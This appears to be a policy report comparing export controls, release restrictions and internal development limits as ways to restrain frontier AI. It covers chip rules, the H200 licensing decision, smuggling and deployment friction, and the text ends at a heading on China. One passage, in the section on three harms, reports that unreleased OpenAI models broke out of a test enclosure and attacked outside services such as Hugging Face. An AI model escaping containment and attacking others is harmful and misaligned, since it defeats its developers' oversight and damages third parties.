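# Export controls, release restrictions and limits on internal development: choosing among ways to restrain advanced AI

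## Three points at which a government can restrain AI

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its day, such as the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build to write text, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A government that wants to restrain such models has three main instruments. An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. A release restriction governs whether, when and to which outsiders a company may offer a model. An internal development limit governs what a company may train and how it may use its computers and its own models for research before any release. These instruments overlap little, although politicians and company leaders describe all of them as ways to slow AI down.

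### One model, from chips to foreign users

An American company that wants to build a new AI model needs compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute comes from data centres full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers measure it in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The company needs no export licence to install its chips in Texas, but a chipmaker that wants to ship the same chips to Shanghai has to deal with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The US has aimed to restrict China's access to advanced chips since 2022 (The Regulatory Review, *The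 United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls*, 2025).

Training comes next, starting with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Each time it makes an error, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with far less compute and more human labour. Training produces a very large file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it. An internal development limit can forbid a training run at this stage or cap the compute it uses. Export controls and release restrictions mostly do not apply to a company that trains domestically and keeps the file to itself, because it has exported and released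 nothing.

The company will usually put the model to work before anyone outside sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, which means making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization". They stress that the internal version often differs from the product. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and may let it read the company's code, change experimental software or start training runs. The chart of Anthropic engineers' output in the company's *When AI builds itself* marks the date when staff gained access to the Claude Mythos Preview model and the later date of its release.

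Internal use matters most when the work is AI research. Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. Policy debates use the term more loosely, for AI systems that do much of the work of building more capable ones. The looser sense is the useful one for a regulator, who would presumably want to act before AI development became fully autonomous. Two kinds of rule target this stage. A research compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to making models more capable. An internal-use lag makes the company wait before it applies a new model to AI research; *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests about nine months.

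A government can also restrain AI at release. A company can release a model with closed weights, keeping the file on its own servers and letting customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, or with open weights, which anyone may download. This choice largely determines how much control the company keeps after release. With closed weights, it can shut an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded open weights, the company cannot recall that copy, and a skilled user can retrain it to remove the refusals its maker built in. Release restrictions range from a ban to milder measures: compulsory testing, a waiting period, government review, or access for vetted users only.

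Foreigners can now subscribe to the model, download it if the weights are open, steal the weights if they are not, or train a weaker model on its answers (distillation). Export law can apply again at this point if a rule lists weights or the technology behind them. It can also apply much earlier, because an export does not legally have to cross a border. The federal definition, *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, includes the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the law treats the release as an export to the person's country of nationality, and that it exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals. Frontier companies employ many engineers from abroad, so a control on model technology could require a company to get licences for some of its own engineers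 and thereby restrict its internal development.

### Pause, moratorium, ban and pacing

Supporters of stopping or slowing AI development use the same terms to mean different things. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that in 2023 a group of forecasters and activists, nearly all of them worried about AI, debated pausing its development but could not agree on what "pause" meant. One participant, David Manheim, concluded that many opponents were attacking something the supporters had never proposed.

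A pause is a temporary halt to making frontier models more capable. The best-known request for one is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Companies can pause voluntarily. If they would not do so quickly, the letter asked governments to "institute a moratorium", which usually means a suspension that an authority imposes until a date passes or a condition is met.

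A moratorium need not suspend model training. A draft bill that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) circulated in March includes the 2023 letter as a finding, but it would suspend the construction of new AI data centres. The office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes this as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". That is a stretch, since companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. US politicians also use "moratorium" for a proposed federal bar on state AI laws, which would restrain state legislatures and leave AI companies with fewer rules to follow.

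A permanent ban has no end date. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill they announced in September 2026, Sanders and Casar propose both a ban and a pause. Their bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would stop only until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. The bill also makes export controls part of a foreign policy against superintelligence, so it uses more than one instrument. In practice, a ban and a moratorium can be hard to tell apart. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public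 support, which is, strictly speaking, a moratorium with a very demanding exit condition.

Pacing, the newest of these words, means slowing the rate at which models become more capable without halting it. The term spread after July 28, 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought so many people could sign because the statement did not call for an immediate slowdown and used the word "pacing" rather than "pause" or "shutdown".

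Many people can support "pacing" AI while wanting quite different things, from no progress at all for a while to merely avoiding an explosion in capabilities. AI Futures Project uses the term to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction, and lists a complete temporary pause as the simplest way to begin. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls the term vague and proposes a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would face incentives to move people and compute out of that research and into serving customers or making further automation safer. Under that scheme, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

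### Three harms

The instruments differ most clearly in which dangers they can address. If a foreign military trains its own model to plan cyberattacks, using its own engineers and data centre, American rules on release or internal research do not bind it. Chip controls can make its training run slower, smaller or more expensive, at least until domestic chips are good enough. Restraining American companies could also have an indirect effect. AI Futures Project argues that slowing them would slow Chinese companies too, which would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. How much this helps depends on how heavily the foreign developer relies on American work, and it would do little against a military with adequate chips and its own methods.

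A criminal in Ohio might use a public model to write malicious software. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI attack tools. The criminal imports no chips, and the deemed-export rule does not apply if they are a US citizen. Release restrictions do apply. Testing before release may catch the dangerous ability, and a vetting rule may keep them from getting an account. A limit on internal development would delay such a model but would not affect who used it after release.

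The remaining case is an accident with a model that has not been released. IFP recounts that unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test enclosure in July 2026 and attacked outside services, among them the AI company Hugging Face. A release restriction would not prevent such an accident, because it does not govern internal use. It may even increase the danger, because if the government delays release without limiting internal use, the company's strongest model spends longer where outsiders cannot watch it. Only a rule on what companies do with models before release addresses the danger directly.

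A strict enough limit on internal development would also prevent criminal misuse, since nobody can misuse a model that no company has built. This is the main attraction of a pause. But such a limit would not restrain foreign militaries, and it would withhold the model from every honest user too.

### What else to ask of each instrument

The three kinds of restraint cause different losses. Under an export control, the chipmaker loses foreign sales and the foreign buyer loses the chips. A release restriction reduces the developer's revenue and leaves customers without the product. Internal limits slow research but do not necessarily reduce income. AI Futures Project proposes that companies devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers, which would keep money coming in while research shrank. Losses can also fall unevenly among developers. Critics of the 2023 letter objected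 that the developers most concerned about safety would be the most likely to honour a pause and would fall behind. One of IFP's criteria for any near-term policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage cautious developers.

An enforcer also has to be able to detect violations, which is easier with physical goods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that advocates favour compute as a point of control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that capabilities and training data are not, though the paper adds that existing policies assume hardware controls are feasible without showing that they are. A public release is even harder to hide, because users, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine the product. Internal use gets no such outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper find that governments cannot reliably tell which systems a company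 runs internally, what those systems can do or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site. An internal-use lag would be even harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

The government's legal authority also varies among these points. BIS already licenses exports and can extend licensing to new items. The authority to limit internal development is less settled. AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to pace development with little preparation, but concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress and that an agency able to compel audits may need a statute.

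Governments face a trade-off between speed and reversibility. An export control takes effect slowly, because chips that a foreign buyer already owns keep running. A government can stop a training run or a closed model within days if it has the authority, but it can restrain open weights only before their release. Lifting a restriction can also be difficult. One worry in the 2023 debate was that chips would keep improving during a pause, so that ending it would bring a sudden jump in capability instead of gradual progress. Matthew Barnett, a participant, had the opposite worry, that the pause might never end. He pointed to the halt to above-ground nuclear testing, which was supposed to be temporary but became permanent. With chips and open weights, the problem is instead that a government can restore a control it has dropped but cannot recover what left the country in the meantime.

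## Export controls on chips and model weights, 2022 to 2026

The current controls on AI chips date from October 7, 2022, when BIS issued a rule meant to keep China from assembling the compute for leading AI models and military supercomputers. BIS has revised the rule repeatedly, often in response to workarounds that sellers or buyers had found. Most revisions tightened the controls, and a few loosened them.

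### How the rules identify a chip

US export law lists advanced chips under control number 3A090 and the computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090, so a seller cannot escape the rule by shipping finished servers. A chip's place on the list depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, rates its H200 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 performs roughly twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same.

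Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The link-speed condition made technical sense because training splits one job among thousands of chips that constantly share results. But Nvidia could easily avoid the licence requirement by slowing the link. It reduced the H100's link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left its processing speed unchanged and sold the modified chip in China as the H800.

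In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance density (TPP divided by the silicon's area in square millimetres) reached 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could have wired together many small chips, each below the limit. A lower tier of control began at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored just under it. However, TPP does not measure memory speed, and the H20 had very fast memory, which often matters more than arithmetic when a trained model is answering users.

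| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | Link speed (GB/s) | Rule for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Presumption of denial |

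Listing means that the seller must apply for a licence, not that exports are banned. BIS and other agencies decide each application under a published policy. They nearly always refuse under a "presumption of denial" but may approve under "case-by-case review". Licence requirements depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a seller has needed a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia is therefore formally as restricted as its parent.

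The controls also cover the machines that make chips. The 2022 rule required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that could make advanced memory or processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, and it barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. Japan and the Netherlands, home to several of the key suppliers, added restrictions in 2023. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and it has never shipped one to China. It has sold China many of its older deep ultraviolet machines, which can still make fairly advanced chips, but at a higher cost. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, to 3A090.

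### The diffusion rule and the first control on weights

By 2024 the controls covered the arms-embargoed countries and, because BIS feared that chips sold there would reach China, much of the Middle East and Central Asia. In its last week, the Biden administration proposed extending the licensing requirement to the rest of the world. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries remained shut out, and all others fell into a large middle group. In the middle group, a company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and each country could take about 50,000 from 2025 to 2027, or double that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.

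Large cloud companies could exceed the caps by becoming approved operators. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies from the US or certain allies could get one authorisation for data centres almost anywhere, while others needed approval for specified locations. An operator with the worldwide authorisation could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25 per cent in the whole group. American operators also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the US.

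The rule contained the first US export licence requirement for model weights, under a new control number, 4E091. The requirement covered closed weights from training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand H200s would take nearly four months to perform that many at their full rated speed, and real training runs achieve well under half that speed. Companies could not store such weights in arms-embargoed countries, and could export them only to organisations from the favoured allies, under strict cybersecurity standards. Foreign customers could still send requests to the models. Open weights were exempt, so the control did not stop a company from publishing its weights.

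The middle group included India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, and several of these governments complained. The Carnegie Endowment found that a buyer could get around the limit by setting up many shell companies and collecting 1,700 chips for each. It proposed a licence-free allowance of about 300 chips, rising over time.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, but left its text in the regulations for another eighteen months. 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when the government issued its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. The delay also confused exporters about older requirements that the rule had moved to new paragraphs. In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain that companies headquartered in China still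 needed licences, because that requirement predated the rule.

### The H200 decision

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences even for the H20, then reversed itself that summer in return for a share of the revenue. It made a larger concession on December 8, 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee for the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20.

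The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the promise into law on January 15. It moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders and that its shipments of the product to China will not exceed half the amount it has shipped to US customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and six other countries. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample of the chips.

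The easier treatment applies only to chips shipped from the United States, but the chipmaker TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. An H200 bound for Shanghai therefore goes first to the United States for testing, and the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. It presumably does this because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The laboratory can identify the chip but not its eventual user. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) argue that the conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect hardware and shell companies can hide the user. They cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

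The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) contains records of applications to export Nvidia and AMD chips. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) adds 43,000 for Baidu and dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. All three companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added to that list only after BIS had approved their licences.

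Few of these chips reached mainland China, mainly because of Beijing. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal". China then began issuing import licences case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each buyer had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips the US allowed it to buy. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

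Nvidia has since stopped these sales, at least for now. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, and that Nvidia has no current plans for more and gave no explanation. Nvidia cannot have booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in that quarter, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200.

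The rules still allow case-by-case review of H200 exports, but this is not producing sales, and Blackwell chips remain under a presumption of denial. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules outside China by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies that have American parents and meet reporting requirements. The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

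### Smuggling, rented chips and the size of BIS

No one knows how many controlled chips have reached China illegally. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. With no official count, they inferred the total from reported cases and market evidence. The top of the range is dozens of times the bottom, so the median is better read as an order of magnitude.

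Prosecutions give a lower bound on chip smuggling that is well below the likely total. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas case alleging that a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips. If the median estimate is roughly right, this case, one of the largest so far, accounts for a few per cent of a single year's smuggling.

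BIS is small for the job. Congress gave it about $191 million in fiscal 2024 to cover all the exports it oversees, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and it had fewer than 600 staff. Grunewald and Fist noted that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler also pushed licensing staff to speed up H200 approvals. BIS had predicted in its January rule that the new policy would bring in 100 more applications a year, but that figure understates the volume of chips involved, since companies sought permission for 3.4 million.

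With so few inspectors, BIS relies heavily on sellers to check their customers. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how weak such checks can be. McGuire (2026) traces the case in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing partly on *New York Times* reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened its controls on companies with Chinese headquarters, a newly formed Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it won a commitment from Alibaba and raised billions of dollars, which it spent on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply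 it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, which had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports; the Justice Department is also investigating. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the hearing failed at its most important task because Huang would not or could not say how many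 chips had gone to Megaspeed. The testimony confirms that smuggling occurs but does not make the estimates any more certain.

Chinese developers could also use chips without smuggling them, by renting time on them in foreign data centres. Tang and Tran called this cloud access a path of least resistance. At the hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). For most of the period, the export rules covered shipments of chips but did not clearly address rental.

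The November rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tries to limit remote access by controlling the hardware. Anyone who ships or transfers controlled chips needs a licence if they know that the receiving data centre will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that were already supplying it have 90 days to obtain a licence or face possible export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across linked sites that share work. That is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. Leading developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to catch any serious training run in one place.

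The November rule may not catch a large job that a customer has split up. Tang and Tran report that if a developer could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters, regulators might have to set their threshold ten times lower, which would mean closer monitoring of ordinary cloud users. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for each user. The same chips can train a language model, so someone will have to check what Chinese customers run on them. BIS will review applications case by case and could approve many of them, although McGuire describes the rule as a prohibition on large rentals.

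### What the controls did to Chinese AI

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, a month later. Both came close to the best American models at the time. According to the company's technical report, it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, at a rental cost of some $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit the 2022 rule, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023. DeepSeek's success, which many commentators took as proof that export controls had failed, is therefore much stronger evidence of a gap in the first rule than of a failure of the revised one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

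Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the measure. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the American lead over the best Chinese model fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Those figures overstate how much Chinese models caught up, because the top models were approaching the maximum score and could no longer pull far ahead. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, since 2023, Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match American ones on an index of many tests, with a range of four to fourteen months. This lag has narrowed at times and widened when American companies released new models.

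Most leading Chinese developers have published their weights, including DeepSeek with V3 and R1 and Alibaba with much of its Qwen family. Chip scarcity may be one reason, since a company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can still win them by letting them run the model on their own hardware. But Meta had plenty of chips and published weights too, and a company that is catching up has commercial reasons to give away models it cannot easily sell. The controls probably encouraged open release without being its main cause. Open release weakens the policy because US export law does not apply to weights that a Chinese company publishes.

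A narrowing gap can appear even if the controls bite hard. Suppose that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose also that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor *g* each year, and that Chinese developers have equally good methods but only a fraction *f* of the leaders' compute. They will then reach any given level later than the leaders by

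ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*) years.

If *g* is 10 and Chinese developers have a fifth of the leaders' compute, the lag is about eight months. If progress accelerates so that *g* is 30, the lag falls below six months, even though the chip shortage is just as bad. With *g* at 10, if China would have half the leaders' compute without controls, it would trail by under four months, so the controls could account for more than half of the eight-month lag. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *f* well, partly because nobody has counted the smuggled and rented chips.

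Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by copying published methods, distilling American models and continuing to use chips they bought before a rule took effect.

The value of the controls depends on where Chinese AI would be without them, and people who disagree about the policy tend to assume different answers. The case for the controls requires that Chinese companies, if free to buy chips, would have built far larger clusters and caught up or gone ahead. The demand for chips is good evidence for this view because it shows how much Chinese companies need them. In the recent licensing round, companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and smugglers risked prison to supply more. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports analysts' view that Beijing allowed in some H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

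Even a developer with efficient methods would normally do better with more chips, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently wanted more. Some critics argue that clever engineering has made the shortage unimportant, and that China's models would be no better now if it had plenty of chips. DeepSeek's efficiency lends this argument some support.

Another criticism is that the controls backfired, because a China with free access to Nvidia's chips would have stayed dependent on them, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would now be weaker. Beijing's conduct in 2026 partly fits this view, since it turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell. Tang and Tran mention reports that Beijing made some import approvals conditional on buying domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and conclude that H200 sales were not altering its push for self-sufficiency. However, China had made that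 push official policy by 2015, well before the chip controls. The controls backfired only if they sped up the push enough to outweigh the compute they denied China, and the evidence so far does not settle whether they did.

McGuire criticizes how the controls were enforced. The relevant comparison is with a regime without companies like Megaspeed or unlicensed rentals, under which the gap would have been wider. Facts that count against the controls, such as large numbers of diverted chips, could justify tightening them just as well as dropping them. On balance, there is strong evidence that Chinese developers are short of compute, but poor evidence of how many months this has delayed them.

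### What the controls cost

Chip sellers bear the most visible losses. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion after the April 2025 licence requirement left it with H20s it could not sell. Huang said the next month that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 in four years. Both figures come from Nvidia, and Huang had been lobbying to relax the rules. Still, James judged in August 2026 that the H200 had come too late because domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. Relaxing the controls would no longer be enough to restore the sales, because Beijing now decides how many American chips to let in.

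This also weakens a popular argument for selling chips to China, that it would remain tied to American technology. Tang and Tran think the H200 may be a stopgap while Chinese production grows. They add that stricter conditions on chips or cloud access can shorten how long American companies have any influence over Chinese AI, because each new requirement gives China another reason to rely on its own hardware.

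Export controls can also burden companies in partner countries that are not the target. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre operator from Singapore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import by filing a report. The Singaporean government responded that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Morrison Foerster says the rule will have major implications for a broad set of industries, and thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rental arrangements are open to challenge. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who doubted that BIS had written the rule.

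The number of such countries tends to grow. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after BIS restricted the Middle East and Central Asia, and predicted that new controls would push it to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months later, BIS added Brazil to its list. Carnegie also warned that if Washington cut off its allies, Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on chipmaking equipment, and other countries would have a strong incentive to support Chinese suppliers. That would undermine efforts to slow China's own production.

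### What the four chip bills would change

In late 2026, Congress was considering four bills, each aimed at a different weakness in the controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit the executive's freedom to relax the rules. BIS currently blocks exports of Blackwell chips to China through its own licensing policy, which it can revise without notice or public comment, as it did for the H200. The bill would make that restriction law for at least 18 months, according to McGuire. As introduced, it would also have let Congress review and block chip sales, much as it reviews arms sales.

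As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of controlled chips after export, and would oblige exporters to tell BIS if they learned of diversion. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but Tang and Tran found that it appeared to work only on the Blackwell generation. Prototypes locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to show that a cluster licensed for Malaysia is in northern China, but not to establish which country a chip near a border is in. The memo's contributors valued the technology mainly because it would help a small agency decide where to look.

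The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control law to cloud services. The November rule covers foreign data centres by controlling the chips they import, which works less well for chips that never leave the United States. The Act would give BIS clear authority over cloud services, so it could require a licence before a Chinese company rents a cluster in Virginia. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities more thoroughly.

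The MATCH Act is intended to limit China's ability to make substitutes by tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. It would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, including older models that the Netherlands still allows. Because ASML is Dutch, the United States would need the Dutch government's agreement or have to assert authority over foreign products that contain or depend on American technology. US law permits this under the foreign direct product rule, but the Carnegie Endowment considered broad use of that power diplomatically and strategically risky.

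## Rules on release and the internal use they miss, 2023 to spring 2026

Export controls leave an American company free to train whatever it likes at home. The first widely noticed request to stop such training was the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 22, 2023. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted a "public and verifiable" six-month pause, during which developers would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. They did not explain how anyone would verify the pause or what finding would end it. No leading developer announced a pause, and in July Musk launched a competing company, xAI.

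That September, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons. If a model showed such an ability, its developer would stop training it, keep it off the market and alert competitors, which would halt work on similar models. Work would resume only after developers had analysed the ability, added safeguards and met a safety threshold. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale. They could not do this once the weights were public, so participants would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

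The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty. Antitrust law is an obstacle to the agreement, because competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. A bigger difficulty is that Alaga and Schuett did not define a failed test or say how alike two models must be before both have to stop. They cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts thought companies should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. The experts did not have to say what was sufficient, so the result shows less agreement than it seems to.

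### Forms of deployment friction

Governments have mostly regulated release instead. Short of a ban, they can make deployment harder in several ways, which differ in how much an enforcer can see.

| Form | What the developer must do | What an enforcer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Run tests, or let an outsider run them, and report the results | The report, and the model itself if the tester has access |
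| Filing | Submit documents and a safety assessment, then obtain a number | Whether a public service has a number |
| Waiting period | Hold a finished model back for a set time | The launch date, but rarely the date the model was finished |
| Staged access | Serve a vetted group before everyone else | The customer list, if the company shares it |
| Government review | Give an agency the model before launch | What the model can do while the agency has it |

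Testing began as a voluntary practice. OpenAI let an outside group, ARC Evals, examine GPT-4 before its 2023 launch, and the group concluded that the version it tested lacked the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the Commerce Department had agreements for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier companies' models before release.

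Staged access dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, such as banks and large technology companies. By June 2, it had added another 150 organisations (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). OpenAI later limited the launch of GPT-5.6 too.

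All these measures depend on a launch, but internal use can begin long before one. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to company documentation cited in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026).

### China's filing system

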